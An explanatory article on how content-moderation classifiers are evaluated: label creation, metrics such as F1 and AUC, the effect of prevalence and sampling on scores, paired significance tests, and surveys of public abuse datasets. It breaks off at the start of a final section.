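# Shared test sets and private data in the evaluation of content-moderation classifiers

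## What a moderation classifier is and how it is tested

A content-moderation classifier is a program that assigns a post, comment, image or chatbot message to a category such as "abusive" or "not abusive". Social media platforms, news sites and chatbot operators use these programs because people write far more than human moderators can read. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser, 2020) defines abusive language broadly, as any language that could offend, demean or marginalize another person. The term covers what researchers have also studied under the narrower names of hate speech, cyberbullying, harassment and toxicity.

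Researchers test how well a classifier works by asking people to label a set of examples, running the classifier on the same examples, and counting how often its labels match the people's labels. Each step involves choices, and two teams that choose differently can publish similar numbers that measure different things.

### From a score to a decision

Most moderation classifiers take in a text and return a number, usually between 0 and 1, rather than a yes or no. In Google's tutorial *Get started with Perspective API*, the reader sends a sample comment to a service that scores toxicity and gets back 0.9. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion, and lists separate scores for insults, threats, profanity and other attributes.

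According to an explanation quoted in a GitHub discussion of Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, a score of 0.8 means that about eight in ten readers would see the comment as toxic. Because the score estimates likelihood rather than severity, a mild insult that nearly everyone recognises as an insult can score higher than a veiled threat.

Turning the score into a decision requires a threshold, a cut-off at or above which a comment counts as abusive. With a threshold of 0.7, the classifier flags a comment that scores 0.72 but not one that scores 0.68. Lowering the threshold catches more abuse but also more harmless comments. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of several commercial moderation services, describes how the customer usually sets the threshold. The customer also decides what a flag leads to. A human moderator may review the comment with the score as a guide, or the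 software may send moderators only the cases close to the threshold, or it may delete the comment automatically. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a help page for a commenting system that news sites use, describes software that first warns the commenter if a comment scores above a default threshold of 0.8. The commenter can then rewrite it, and if the new version still scores too high, it goes to the moderators.

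Researchers also have to pick thresholds, and they pick different ones for the same program. The reply in the GitHub discussion suggests starting at 0.7 for Detoxify and adjusting according to how much the user minds each kind of error. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) uses 0.6 as the usual threshold for Detoxify's original English model. *@GrokSet* (2026) applies 0.9 to the same model's general toxicity score and 0.6 to its obscenity score. A comment with a general toxicity score of 0.75 would therefore count as toxic in the first study but not in the second.

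A threshold can also be chosen using data. *FlexGuard* (2026) presents a guard model, which is a language model trained to label user messages or chatbot replies as safe or unsafe. This one returns a risk score from 0 to 100. An operator can use a preset threshold (20 for strict enforcement, 40 for moderate, 60 for loose) or try every threshold on a small labelled sample and keep the one that performs best on it.

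### How people make the labels

The obvious way to choose posts for labelling is to sample them at random. Schmidt and Wiegand point out in *A Survey on Hate Speech Detection using Natural Language Processing* that hateful comments are so much rarer than benign ones that annotators must read a great many to find a useful number. Some teams instead search a platform for topics or words that tend to attract abuse. This raises the share of abusive posts, but skews the dataset towards the kinds of abuse the search terms bring in.

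The annotators, who may be trained experts or paid crowd workers, then label each post using written guidelines. These define the categories and should settle difficult cases, such as swearing with no target or a slur that someone quotes to complain about it. Several people usually label each post. If they disagree, the team may use the majority's label, ask a senior annotator to decide, or drop the post. Dropping contested posts makes the dataset cleaner and easier for any classifier tested on it.

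Researchers call the labels produced by this process gold labels. The name somewhat overstates their authority, because a gold label records what particular people decided under particular instructions. A classifier "makes an error" when its output differs from that decision.

To show how consistent the annotators were, teams usually publish a kappa value. Plain percentage agreement misleads when one category is common. Suppose two annotators each read 1,000 comments and each call 100 of them abusive, but only 60 are the same comments. They agree on those 60 and on 860 harmless ones, or 92% of the total. Yet two people who handed out 100 "abusive" labels at random would also agree often. Following the calculation in *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification*, chance agreement is the sum, over the categories, of the two annotators' shares multiplied together: 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9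 = 0.82. Kappa is then

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56.

The annotators achieved a little over half of the agreement available beyond chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for no more agreement than chance would give, and negative for less than that (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025, *Measuring agreement among several raters*). The version used here, Cohen's kappa, covers two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa covers larger groups. Many papers call values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". These labels come from the statisticians Landis and Koch, and *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a medical study that uses them, acknowledges that the bands are arbitrary.

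A single kappa can also hide disagreement concentrated in one category. *Tackling Online Abuse* (Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova, 2019) describes a corpus of 16,907 tweets labelled as racist, sexist or neither. The kappa was 0.84, but 85% of the disagreements concerned sexism. Kappa measures only agreement among annotators, so a team with a different definition of abuse could label the same tweets differently but just as consistently.

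### Training, validation and test sets

Researchers divide the labelled data into three sets. They train the classifier on the training set, then use the validation set, also called the development set, to compare versions and choose settings, including the threshold. They use the test set only to measure the finished classifier.

Test examples are kept separate from training examples because a classifier can do well on examples it has effectively seen before. Data leakage occurs when information from the test set reaches the classifier during training. This can happen when copies of one post are in both sets. It can also happen less obviously, when a researcher runs many variants on the test set and keeps whichever scores best, a practice that Stanford NLP's textbook chapter *Evaluation of text classification* warns beginners about. No variant has trained on the test examples, but the researcher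 has still tuned the system to them. The chapter advises fixing everything before running one final experiment.

A small dataset makes for a small test set, and when that set has only a few dozen abusive comments, a handful of them can noticeably change the score. Researchers commonly address this with cross-validation. In the ten-fold version, they split the data into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, repeat until each part has served as the test set, and average the ten scores. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in *Speech and Language Processing* that because every example is used for testing at some point, researchers who read their data for ideas on improving the classifier are peeking at the test set. They recommend setting aside a fixed test set and cross-validating within the training data.

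The ten parts used in cross-validation are normally chosen at random, so a second team needs both the data and a record of which examples went into each part to run the same test and compare results.

### One table of counts, several scores

Take a test set of 1,000 comments, of which annotators labelled 100 abusive and 900 harmless. The share of abusive examples, which researchers call prevalence, is 10%. That is not far from real datasets: Mishra and colleagues list a set of 115,864 Wikipedia comments in which 11.7% contain personal attacks. An invented classifier, with its threshold at 0.7, produces these counts:

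| | Annotators: abusive | Annotators: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Classifier passes | 40 | 870 | 910 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

**Accuracy** is the share of all decisions that match the annotators', here (60 + 870) / 1,000 = 0.93. A program that never flags anything would find no abuse and still reach 0.90 on the same comments.

**Precision** is the share of flagged comments that are abusive, here 60 / 90 = 0.67. **Recall** is the share of abusive comments that the classifier flags, here 60 / 100 = 0.60. Low precision hurts commenters whose harmless posts are removed, and low recall hurts the targets of insults that stay up.

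**F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.63 here. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers than an ordinary average is, so a classifier needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1.

All three figures are for the "abusive" class. The same calculations for the harmless class give a precision of 870 / 910 = 0.96, a recall of 870 / 900 = 0.97 and an F1 of 0.96. A paper that reports a single F1 must therefore either choose one class or combine the two.

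**Macro F1** is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, here (0.63 + 0.96) / 2 = 0.80, so the 100 abusive comments count as much as the 900 harmless ones. **Micro F1** pools the decisions for all classes before calculating precision and recall. When each comment has exactly one label, every mistake is both a false alarm for the class the program chose and a miss for the correct class. Pooled precision and recall are therefore equal, and *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) shows that micro F1 then equals accuracy, here 0.93. Some papers instead weight each class's F1 by the size of the class, which also gives 0.93 for this table.

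Even "macro F1" is ambiguous. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two formulas in use under that name. One averages the F1 scores of the classes, as above. The other averages precision and recall separately over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. On the table above, the results are 0.796 and 0.797. In extreme cases the gap can reach 0.5, and the choice of formula can change which of two classifiers ranks higher.

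All of these scores describe the classifier at one threshold. Moving the threshold changes every count:

| Threshold | Abusive comments flagged (of 100) | Harmless comments flagged (of 900) | Precision | Recall | F1, abusive class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 5 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 30 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 90 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| 0.3 | 97 | 270 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.42 |

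The **ROC curve** (for "receiver operating characteristic") plots each threshold as a point, with the share of harmless comments flagged on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical. The row for 0.7 gives the point (0.03, 0.60) and the row for 0.3 gives (0.30, 0.97). The curve joins the points from the bottom left corner to the top right. The **area under the curve**, or AUC, summarises it in one number, which is about 0.93 for these four thresholds. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen abusive comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, give 0.5 as the value for random guessing, whatever the prevalence. Precision and F1, by contrast, change with prevalence.

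AUC therefore measures how well a classifier orders comments. A website still has to choose a threshold, and *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), which proposes related measures for toxicity classifiers, cautions that good performance across all thresholds does not guarantee the same results at each one. The invented classifier has an AUC of 0.93 but misses 40 of every 100 abusive comments at a threshold of 0.7.

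### Common test sets, private data and two published numbers

A common test set, or benchmark, is a fixed set of labelled examples that several studies use, so their scores are based on the same material. An example from outside moderation is Reuters-21578, a collection of newswire articles for sorting by topic. According to the Stanford NLP chapter, researchers almost always divide it the same way, into 9,603 training and 3,299 test documents. A shared task is a competition built around such a set, in which all teams also follow the same scoring rules.

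Sharing the examples also helps researchers judge whether one classifier's lead over another is luck. If classifier A beats classifier B by 0.04 on one test set, the lead may not hold on another. Jurafsky and Martin describe a check called the paired bootstrap, which draws thousands of artificial test sets from the original and measures how the lead varies among them. The method requires both classifiers' answers to the same examples.

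A private dataset is labelled data that other researchers cannot obtain. Researchers reproduce a result when they get the same numbers from the same data and code, and replicate it when they get the same finding from new data. (Some disciplines use the two words the other way round.) Reproduction can expose a programming mistake, a leak from the test set or an unstated threshold, while replication can show that a finding was not a quirk of one sample. Outsiders cannot reproduce a result that depends on private data. They can try to replicate it, but if they fail, they cannot tell whether the original result was wrong or the new comments were different.

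Suppose study A reports a score of 0.93 for its classifier and study B reports 0.80 for its own. These scores alone don't show that A's classifier is better. The invented classifier above scored both 0.93 in micro F1 and 0.80 in macro F1 on the same 1,000 comments at the same threshold. Even if both studies used the same formula, they may have drawn their comments from different platforms, given their annotators different definitions of abuse, or set their thresholds differently. If either dataset is private, readers can't test both classifiers on it. What can a reader conclude from the two scores, and what would the researchers have had to share to make them comparable?

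## Why scores from different test sets cannot be ranked

Even if studies A and B had avoided the confusion over formulas and both reported F1 for the abusive class at a sensibly chosen threshold, each score would still depend on the comments in that study's test set as well as on the classifier. The effect of prevalence is the easiest to examine because we can calculate it with simple arithmetic.

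### Prevalence

Take a test set of N comments, of which a share p is abusive. The classifier flags a share r of the abusive comments, which is its recall, and a share f of the harmless ones, which is its false-positive rate. It therefore flags N × p × r abusive comments and N × (1 − p) × f harmless ones. Precision is the abusive part of everything flagged, and N cancels out:

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

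Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020) derive the same formula from Bayes' theorem in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*. Precision depends heavily on p, but recall and the false-positive rate do not depend on it, because each is calculated within a single class. The table below shows one classifier, with r fixed at 0.80 and f at 0.05, on four test sets.

| Prevalence | Precision | F1, abusive class | Macro F1 | Accuracy |
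|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| 36.7% | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 5.9% | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.95 |

The classifier is the same in every row. In 10,000 comments at 1% prevalence, it catches 80 of the 100 abusive ones but also flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless ones, which is 495 false alarms. Accuracy rises as prevalence falls, because the classifier is better at passing harmless comments than at catching abusive ones. Prevalence in real collections spans this range. The 36.7% figure comes from Vidgen and Derczynski's review of public datasets, *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review* (2020). In *HateDay* (2024), Tonneau, Liu and colleagues found that 1.0% of German tweets in a random sample from a single day were hateful.

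A better classifier can therefore have a lower published score. A classifier with a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.03 is better on both measures than the one in the table. But its F1 is 0.76 when tested at 5.9% prevalence, while the weaker classifier's F1 is 0.85 at 36.7%.

Brabec and colleagues point out that prevalence can also change which of two classifiers scores higher on the same comments, and they warn that a researcher could choose the prevalence that favors a particular classifier. For example, a more cautious classifier than the one in the table, with a recall of 0.60 and a false-positive rate of 0.01, has a lower F1 at 50% prevalence (0.75 against 0.86) but a higher F1 at 1% (0.46 against 0.24). The two F1 scores are equal at about 10%.

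If two test sets differed only in prevalence, readers could correct for the difference. They can calculate precision at any prevalence from recall r and false-positive rate f, and if a study does not publish f, they can calculate it from precision, recall and prevalence. They cannot make this correction from an F1 score alone.

However, the correction is only as accurate as the estimate of f. Suppose a classifier flags 25 of the 500 harmless comments in a test set, so f is 0.05. Another random sample of that size could easily have produced 15 or 35 false alarms. With recall at 0.80, precision at 1% prevalence would be 0.21 with 15 false alarms and 0.10 with 35. Brabec and colleagues therefore recommend keeping every example, for a steadier estimate of f, and adjusting the prevalence in the formula, rather than discarding examples to match the real platform's prevalence.

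### Harder and easier comments

The table assumes that f stays at 0.05 whichever harmless comments researchers collect. Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, tested that assumption indirectly. They trained classifiers on tweets and reported results separately for test tweets with and without a word from published lists of slurs and swear words. A classifier built on BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt for such tasks, wrongly flagged 11 of the 294 harmless tweets without a listed word (3.7%) and 88 of the 518 with one (17%). The labelling rules were the same for both groups.

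A test set's false-positive rate is an average over the kinds of harmless post it contains. If a team finds its posts by searching for slurs, most of the harmless ones will be harder to classify, such as posts that quote a slur or use it among friends. At a recall of 0.80 and a prevalence of 5.9%, raising the false-positive rate from 0.0375 to 0.17 lowers precision from 0.57 to 0.23.

Keyword searches also tend to select abusive posts that are easier to detect. BERT caught 55% of the hateful tweets that contained a listed word but only 4 of the 15 that did not. Fifteen tweets are too few to give a reliable rate, but a difference in this direction is plausible because a slur is a strong clue. Rahman and colleagues note that a dataset built entirely by keyword search has no hateful posts outside its word list, so it omits the abuse that is hardest for classifiers to recognise. Whether a keyword-based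 test set yields higher or lower scores than a random sample depends on which of the two effects is larger.

Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, measured how much scores vary between datasets when the method stays the same. They merged the categories in each of six datasets into "abusive" and "not abusive", then trained and tested the same kind of text classifier on each dataset by ten-fold cross-validation. Macro F1 ranged from 70.4 to 88.2 on a scale of 0 to 100. How openly abusive the posts were explains the ranking better than prevalence does. In the highest-scoring dataset, 76.9% of the abusive posts contained a word from a lexicon of abusive terms, compared with 32.7% in the lowest-scoring one. Prevalence does not explain the ranking, since 9.6% of posts were abusive in the highest-scoring dataset and 58.1% in the lowest-scoring one.

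One widely used collection of tweets did not fit this pattern. Only 44.4% of its abusive tweets contained such a word, yet the classifier scored 80.5. Its creators searched for topics likely to attract abuse and picked up many sexist tweets about women as football commentators, so "football" and "commentator" appeared almost only in abusive examples. When Wiegand and colleagues removed 25 such topic words, the score fell to 74.7. They also tested a classifier trained on the full collection on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It labelled 70% of them abusive, although at most 5% were. The sampling had made the test set easier because the classifier could rely on topic words that did not indicate abuse elsewhere.

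These six datasets also differ in size and platform, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of sampling. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, reduced that problem by drawing different samples from one large set of comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They used the same method and sample size, 20,000 comments, throughout. F1 for the abusive class was 65.6 with randomly drawn comments and 52.0 with comments that mentioned contentious topics such as immigration or feminism.

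Part of that fall comes from prevalence, which was 9.5% in the random draws and 6.2% in the topic samples. Changing only the prevalence in the formula, and keeping the recall and false-positive rate from the random draws, would lower F1 to about 63. The other 11 points must come from the comments themselves, including the ones the classifier trained on. Razo and Kübler then repeated the random sampling on comments from another platform, Civil Comments. Prevalence there was 8.1%, and F1 was only 33.7. They concluded that the source of the text can matter more than the sampling strategy.

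### Different definitions of abuse

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) tested how much the written definition of a category changes the labels given to the same examples. One language model labeled 392 conversations from HarmBench, a collection for testing chatbot safety, under six definitions of each category. Four came from published sources, including OpenAI's moderation service and Meta's guard model Llama Guard 3, and Berlin and Swanda wrote the other two, a single paragraph and a detailed rulebook. For non-violent crime, labels made under different definitions disagreed on 20.9% to 58.7% of conversations. A classifier that followed one definition perfectly would therefore score between 41% and 79% accuracy against labels made under another.

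For hate speech the disagreement was only 3 to 20 per 1,000, but HarmBench has no hate-speech category, so every definition probably excludes most of its conversations. Social media posts contain many more borderline cases, especially crude insults that do not target a group. *To Jev or Not?* (2026), a comparison of hate-speech classifiers, uses a dataset with the labels "hate speech", "offensive" and "normal", and merges the last two into "non-hate". Wiegand and colleagues instead merged all subtypes of abuse into one abusive class. A classifier that flags a crude insult makes a false alarm under the first mapping and a correct decision under the second.

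The choice of mapping affects many posts. In the random samples that Tonneau and colleagues collected, offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones by 2.5 to 1 in French and 19 to 1 in Portuguese. Counting both as abusive, instead of only the hateful ones, would multiply prevalence by 3.5 and 20 respectively. It would also change the classifiers' measured precision. On average, 32.3% of the 50 tweets that the best model for each language or country rated most hateful were offensive but not hateful. These tweets count as errors when the task is to find hate speech, but would count as correct if the task were to find abusive language in general.

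Two datasets can both use the label "hate speech" but define it differently. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) warns that identical labels can have different meanings, which makes classifiers harder to compare. The same problem arises when researchers test a ready-made service on their own data. *Digital Guardians* (2025), which ran the Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation service on comments from German newspapers, notes that neither service uses the definition behind the dataset's labels. Some of the errors counted in such a test therefore reflect different definitions of hate speech.

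### Paired comparison on a common test set

Even with identical definitions and similar comments, separate test sets make it harder to tell whether a lead is luck. Suppose an older classifier labels 1,700 of 2,000 comments correctly and a newer one 1,740, so their accuracies are 85% and 87%. If each had its own 2,000 comments, the standard error of the gap, meaning the amount by which it typically varies from sample to sample, would be

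√(0.85 × 0.15 / 2,000 + 0.87 × 0.13 / 2,000) ≈ 0.011.

Dividing the gap of 0.02 by the standard error gives z ≈ 1.8. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if z is at least 1.96, so this lead could plausibly be due to chance.

Now suppose both classifiers labelled the same 2,000 comments, with these results:

| | Newer classifier correct | Newer classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
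| Older classifier correct | 1,670 | 30 |
| Older classifier wrong | 70 | 230 |

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) describes McNemar's test as the standard test for comparing classifiers on the same items. The test uses only the 100 comments that exactly one classifier got right. If the two classifiers were equally good, those comments would split roughly evenly, like coin tosses. They actually split 70 to 30, which gives z = (70 − 30) / √100 = 4. A gap that large would almost never arise by chance.

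Both calculations use the same two totals. The paired test is stronger here because the classifiers tend to make mistakes on the same comments, so most of the luck in drawing the test set affects both scores alike. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the classifiers would have differed on about 482 comments instead of 100, and the paired test would also have given a z of 1.8. With separate test sets, each study would need about 9,600 comments to reach a z of 4.

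The saving is usually smaller than in this example. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that, across 40 comparisons on a public leaderboard of language models, the usual unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many test items as the paired test. Even with a shared test set, 11 of the 40 comparisons had too few items to reliably detect a gap of the observed size. Card and colleagues found the same problem in general language processing. On one benchmark of 1,725 sentence pairs, they estimated that an improvement had to reach about 1.6 percentage points to be reliably detectable, while the improvements that papers claimed averaged 0.6 points.

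McNemar's test compares accuracy and the paired bootstrap can compare F1, but neither works from published averages. An unpaired test can work from totals, but it assumes that both sets of comments come from the same distribution. If studies A and B used comments from different platforms, a z of 4 would mean only that the gap between their scores was unlikely to be due to chance, and the difference in comments could still have caused it.

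### Measures that do not depend on prevalence

Researchers could rank classifiers by measures that prevalence does not affect, instead of by F1. Opitz (2024) checked the common measures in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*. Macro recall, the plain average of the recall for each class, stays the same when the mix of classes changes, and for the classifier in the first table it is 0.875 in every row. Accuracy, macro precision, both versions of macro F1 and weighted F1 all change with prevalence. So does kappa when researchers use it to score a classifier, falling from 0.75 at 50% prevalence to 0.22 at 1%. Kappa between annotators also changes with prevalence. Rahman and colleagues report a kappa of 0.16 for annotators who agreed 72% of the time, and caution against comparing kappa values across studies.

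The ROC curve and the area under it are also unaffected by prevalence, because the curve plots recall against the false-positive rate. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) recommends the area partly for this reason. Brabec and colleagues are less enthusiastic, because much of the area can come from thresholds at which the classifier flags a large share of harmless posts, and no platform with little abuse would choose those. The usual alternative is the area under the precision-recall curve, which concentrates on the abusive class but changes with prevalence, so it can reverse a ranking as F1 can.

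Recall and the false-positive rate stay constant across two test sets only if the abusive comments in both are of the same kind, and the harmless ones are too. The formula for projecting precision onto a new dataset relies on the same condition, and Opitz notes that it ignores any change in the type of text. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, recall and the false-positive rate both changed with the presence of listed words, and adjusting for prevalence cannot correct that.

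Medical researchers call a similar problem the spectrum effect. A diagnostic test's sensitivity (its recall) and specificity (one minus its false-positive rate) can change with the population tested, although doctors often treat them as fixed. According to Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, a test developed among people at high risk typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity in a lower-risk population. They advise care when comparing tests evaluated in different populations.

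Changing the definition has a more direct effect because it moves comments from one class to the other, which alters recall, the false-positive rate and the ROC curve.

### When a ranking across test sets is legitimate

Scores from different test sets can be compared fairly if the sets are random samples from the same pool, such as one website over the same few weeks, and the annotators followed the same guidelines. Both studies must also use the same measure, choose their thresholds without looking at the test comments, and have enough comments for an unpaired test. Any differences in prevalence then come from chance or from deliberate sampling within each class, and the formula can account for them.

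Even then, a small lead is weak evidence that one classifier is better. When Razo and Kübler drew three random samples of 20,000 comments from the same Wikipedia collection, the same method scored 64.6, 65.6 and 66.6.

For test sets from different pools, researchers could run a third classifier on both and use the gap between its scores to estimate how much harder one set is. This works only if the harder set lowers every classifier's score by the same amount. Results from Rahman and colleagues give reason to doubt that. When the three classifiers they tested are ranked by F1 on the harmless class, the order on tweets with listed words is the reverse of the order on tweets without them. The gaps were small, 0.5 to 1.5 points, so chance may account for some of this.

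Readers also need to be able to check that these conditions hold. With a public dataset, they can count how many harmless posts contain slurs, relabel a sample under another definition, or run both classifiers on it so that they no longer need to compare scores from different test sets. The owner of a private dataset can publish the numbers of true and false positives and negatives, which is enough to correct for prevalence. But readers cannot tell from these counts how hard the comments were to classify, and even with detailed labelling guidelines, they must trust that the annotators applied them as written.

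## What surveys of the literature found

Since 2017, several teams have surveyed the research on abusive language and recorded who shares data, how large the datasets are, and how their creators chose and labelled the posts. Because these teams compared datasets without re-running the classifiers, their counts show how scattered the test sets are, but not how many published rankings would change on a common test set.

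### Early surveys

In 2017 Schmidt and Wiegand reviewed the features that classifiers use to recognise hate speech, such as single words, grammatical relations between words, and facts about the person posting. They could not say which learning method worked best, because they found no studies that compared the methods. No benchmark was generally accepted, so researchers usually collected and labelled their own data, and most of the datasets were not public. The posts came from nine sites and networks, including Twitter, Yahoo, Instagram and Usenet.

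One study of Instagram reported that posts with more comments attracted more hate speech, and another reported the reverse. The second study covered celebrities' accounts, where people may behave differently, but readers could not test that explanation without both sets of posts.

Dataset size can cause similar disagreements. Some classifiers group words with similar meanings so that they can handle words that were not in the training data. Schmidt and Wiegand argue that this matters a great deal when training data is scarce and much less when it is plentiful. Two teams with datasets of different sizes could therefore reach different conclusions about the technique, each correct for its own data.

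Schmidt and Wiegand do not describe how they searched for papers, so their "most" is an informed impression rather than a count. Nunes and Fortuna (2018), in *A Survey on Automatic Detection of Hate Speech in Text*, used explicit search criteria and found the same problem. Most of the teams they covered had built their own datasets, usually with fewer than 10,000 entries. Differences between these datasets were one reason Nunes and Fortuna could not tell which approach performed best.

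### Sixty-three public datasets

Vidgen and Derczynski made the first large count of online abuse datasets. Between February 2019 and February 2020 they searched two academic databases and a preprint server for papers describing labelled datasets of online abuse. Two researchers read every candidate paper, and a third then tried to obtain the data. They kept a dataset only if outsiders could download it or get it on request, which left 63, all released between 2016 and 2020. Their figures therefore cover only data available to outsiders and don't show how much private data exists.

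Twitter supplied posts for 39 of the 63 datasets, partly because it made its data easy to collect. Facebook appears in six, and Reddit and YouTube in one each. English is the most common language, with 25 datasets, followed by Arabic with six.

The datasets range from 469 posts to 17 million. If the smallest had an average share of abusive posts and a team kept a fifth of it for testing, the test set would contain about 34 abusive posts. Each one the classifier missed would lower recall by about three percentage points.

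The average share of 36.7% is an unweighted mean across datasets that range from 1% to 100% abusive. Vidgen and Derczynski estimate that abuse probably makes up less than 1% of ordinary traffic. Precision measured on these datasets therefore tends to be far higher than it would be in ordinary traffic. Four of the datasets contain no harmless posts, so a researcher who tests on only one of those four cannot measure false alarms.

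The labelling is harder to compare. Experts or trained workers labelled 28 of the datasets, but "expert" could mean anything from an undergraduate with modest training to a researcher with a doctorate in the study of prejudice. Creators published no annotation guidelines for 27 datasets and only a brief summary for another 20. Some may have had detailed rules and left them out of a short paper, but outsiders still cannot relabel a sample by the same rules.

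Researchers test on the same few datasets to some extent, which makes it matter less that there are 63. Vidgen and Derczynski note that the collections created by Waseem and Hovy, Davidson and colleagues, and Wulczyn and colleagues dominate the field, especially in studies that propose new classifiers.

### Six well-known datasets

The table below compares those three with three others. Most of the details come from *In Data We Trust* (Madukwe, Gao and Xue, 2020), which examined 17 hate speech datasets. For the Wikipedia comments, the size and prevalence come from Mishra and colleagues, and the sampling method comes from *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025), a survey of 135 datasets. Gab is a social network that tolerates more offensive speech than mainstream platforms.

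| Dataset | Source | Labels | Sampling | Posts | Abusive share | Training and test split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, 2016 | Twitter | racism, sexism, neither | searches on topics likely to attract abuse | 16,914 | 31.7% | no fixed split |
| Wulczyn and colleagues, 2017 | Wikipedia comments | personal attack or not | random | 115,864 | 11.7% | not rated by Madukwe and colleagues |
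| Davidson and colleagues, 2017 | Twitter | hate speech, offensive, neither | search for words from a hate-speech lexicon | 24,802 | 83.2% (hate speech alone 5.8%) | varies: five-fold, ten-fold, 75/25 |
| Founta and colleagues, 2018 | Twitter | abusive, hateful, spam, normal | random, boosted to include more abuse | 80,000 | 18.5% (hateful alone 7.5%) | varies: 80/20, 80/10/10 |
| Qian and colleagues, 2019 | Reddit | hate speech or not | keyword search in forums known for toxic posts | 22,324 | 23.5% | no fixed split |
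| Qian and colleagues, 2019 | Gab | hate speech or not | keyword search | 33,776 | 43.2% | no fixed split |

No two rows of the table match on all four of source, labels, sampling and prevalence. The variety is greater than the table shows, because researchers change the datasets before using them.

Researchers disagree, for example, over which two of the three Davidson labels to merge. According to Madukwe and colleagues, some teams combined "offensive" with "hate speech", and another combined it with "neither". A program that flags every tweet has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of tweets in the positive class, so its F1 is 0.91 under the first mapping and 0.11 under the second. A classifier's F1 should be compared with that baseline, which readers can't work out from a paper that describes its test set only as "the Davidson dataset".

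Founta's tweets raise a similar problem. One later team deleted the spam and merged "hateful" with "abusive". Deleting the spam alone raises the abusive share from 18.5% to 23.9%, based on the original proportions.

Madukwe and colleagues list four sizes that studies reported for the Davidson data (24,802, 24,783, 14,509 and 3,000 tweets) and found three ways of dividing it into training and test examples. Some teams deleted usernames and links, and others replaced them with placeholders or used them as features. Two studies that name the same dataset may therefore have tested on different tweets, or on different versions of the same tweets. Madukwe and colleagues write that a fair comparison of classifiers under these conditions would require each researcher to re-run every earlier study, which they call impractical and costly.

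Three datasets dominate the field, and scores on the same dataset are more comparable than scores on unrelated collections because the platform and labelling rules are the same. But without a fixed list of test examples, researchers cannot use paired tests such as McNemar's, and part of the difference between two scores may come from different test splits.

### Whether any dataset qualifies as a benchmark

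Madukwe and colleagues contrast this with image recognition, where researchers compare methods on collections such as CIFAR-10, whose creators fixed which pictures are for training and which are for testing. They then list six conditions for a hate speech benchmark:

- Researchers can obtain it easily.
- Everyone uses the same training, validation and test split.
- Its format does not lose examples over time, as happens when a team releases only post identifiers.
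- Studies use a common measure.
- It is free of bias, for instance against a dialect or towards a few prolific authors.
- Its creators have cleaned the text, or published the code for doing so.

Madukwe and colleagues rated five public datasets: Waseem and Hovy's, Davidson's, Founta's, Qian's, and HatEval, a set of English and Spanish tweets about women and immigrants. All five met the first condition. Davidson's, Qian's and HatEval also met the third, because their creators released the text itself. None met any of the other four, and the researchers concluded that no benchmark for hate speech detection existed.

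That verdict partly follows from the conditions themselves. Madukwe and colleagues accept that no dataset is free of bias, so no dataset could meet the conditions if they were read strictly. Their rating of HatEval is also doubtful, because HatEval comes from a shared task, which normally has a fixed test set. They did not rate Hateful Memes, a collection of 10,000 images with text that Facebook's researchers released in 2020 with fixed validation and test portions. Their evidence on the Davidson and Founta data is stronger, because it comes from what other teams did with those tweets.

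Madukwe and colleagues also tabulated the availability of 12 datasets and marked six as not public. Another dataset, not in the table, had been public until its creators' institution changed what they could share. A systematic review of 64 hate speech datasets and word lists, with searches up to April 2020, found a similar proportion. For 29 of the 64, the papers gave no working link and no other way to get the data. All 11 competition datasets were obtainable, as were 24 other resources, 23 of them public and one available on request. The reviewers did not look further, so some of the 29 may have been available to anyone who asked.

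### The count since 2020

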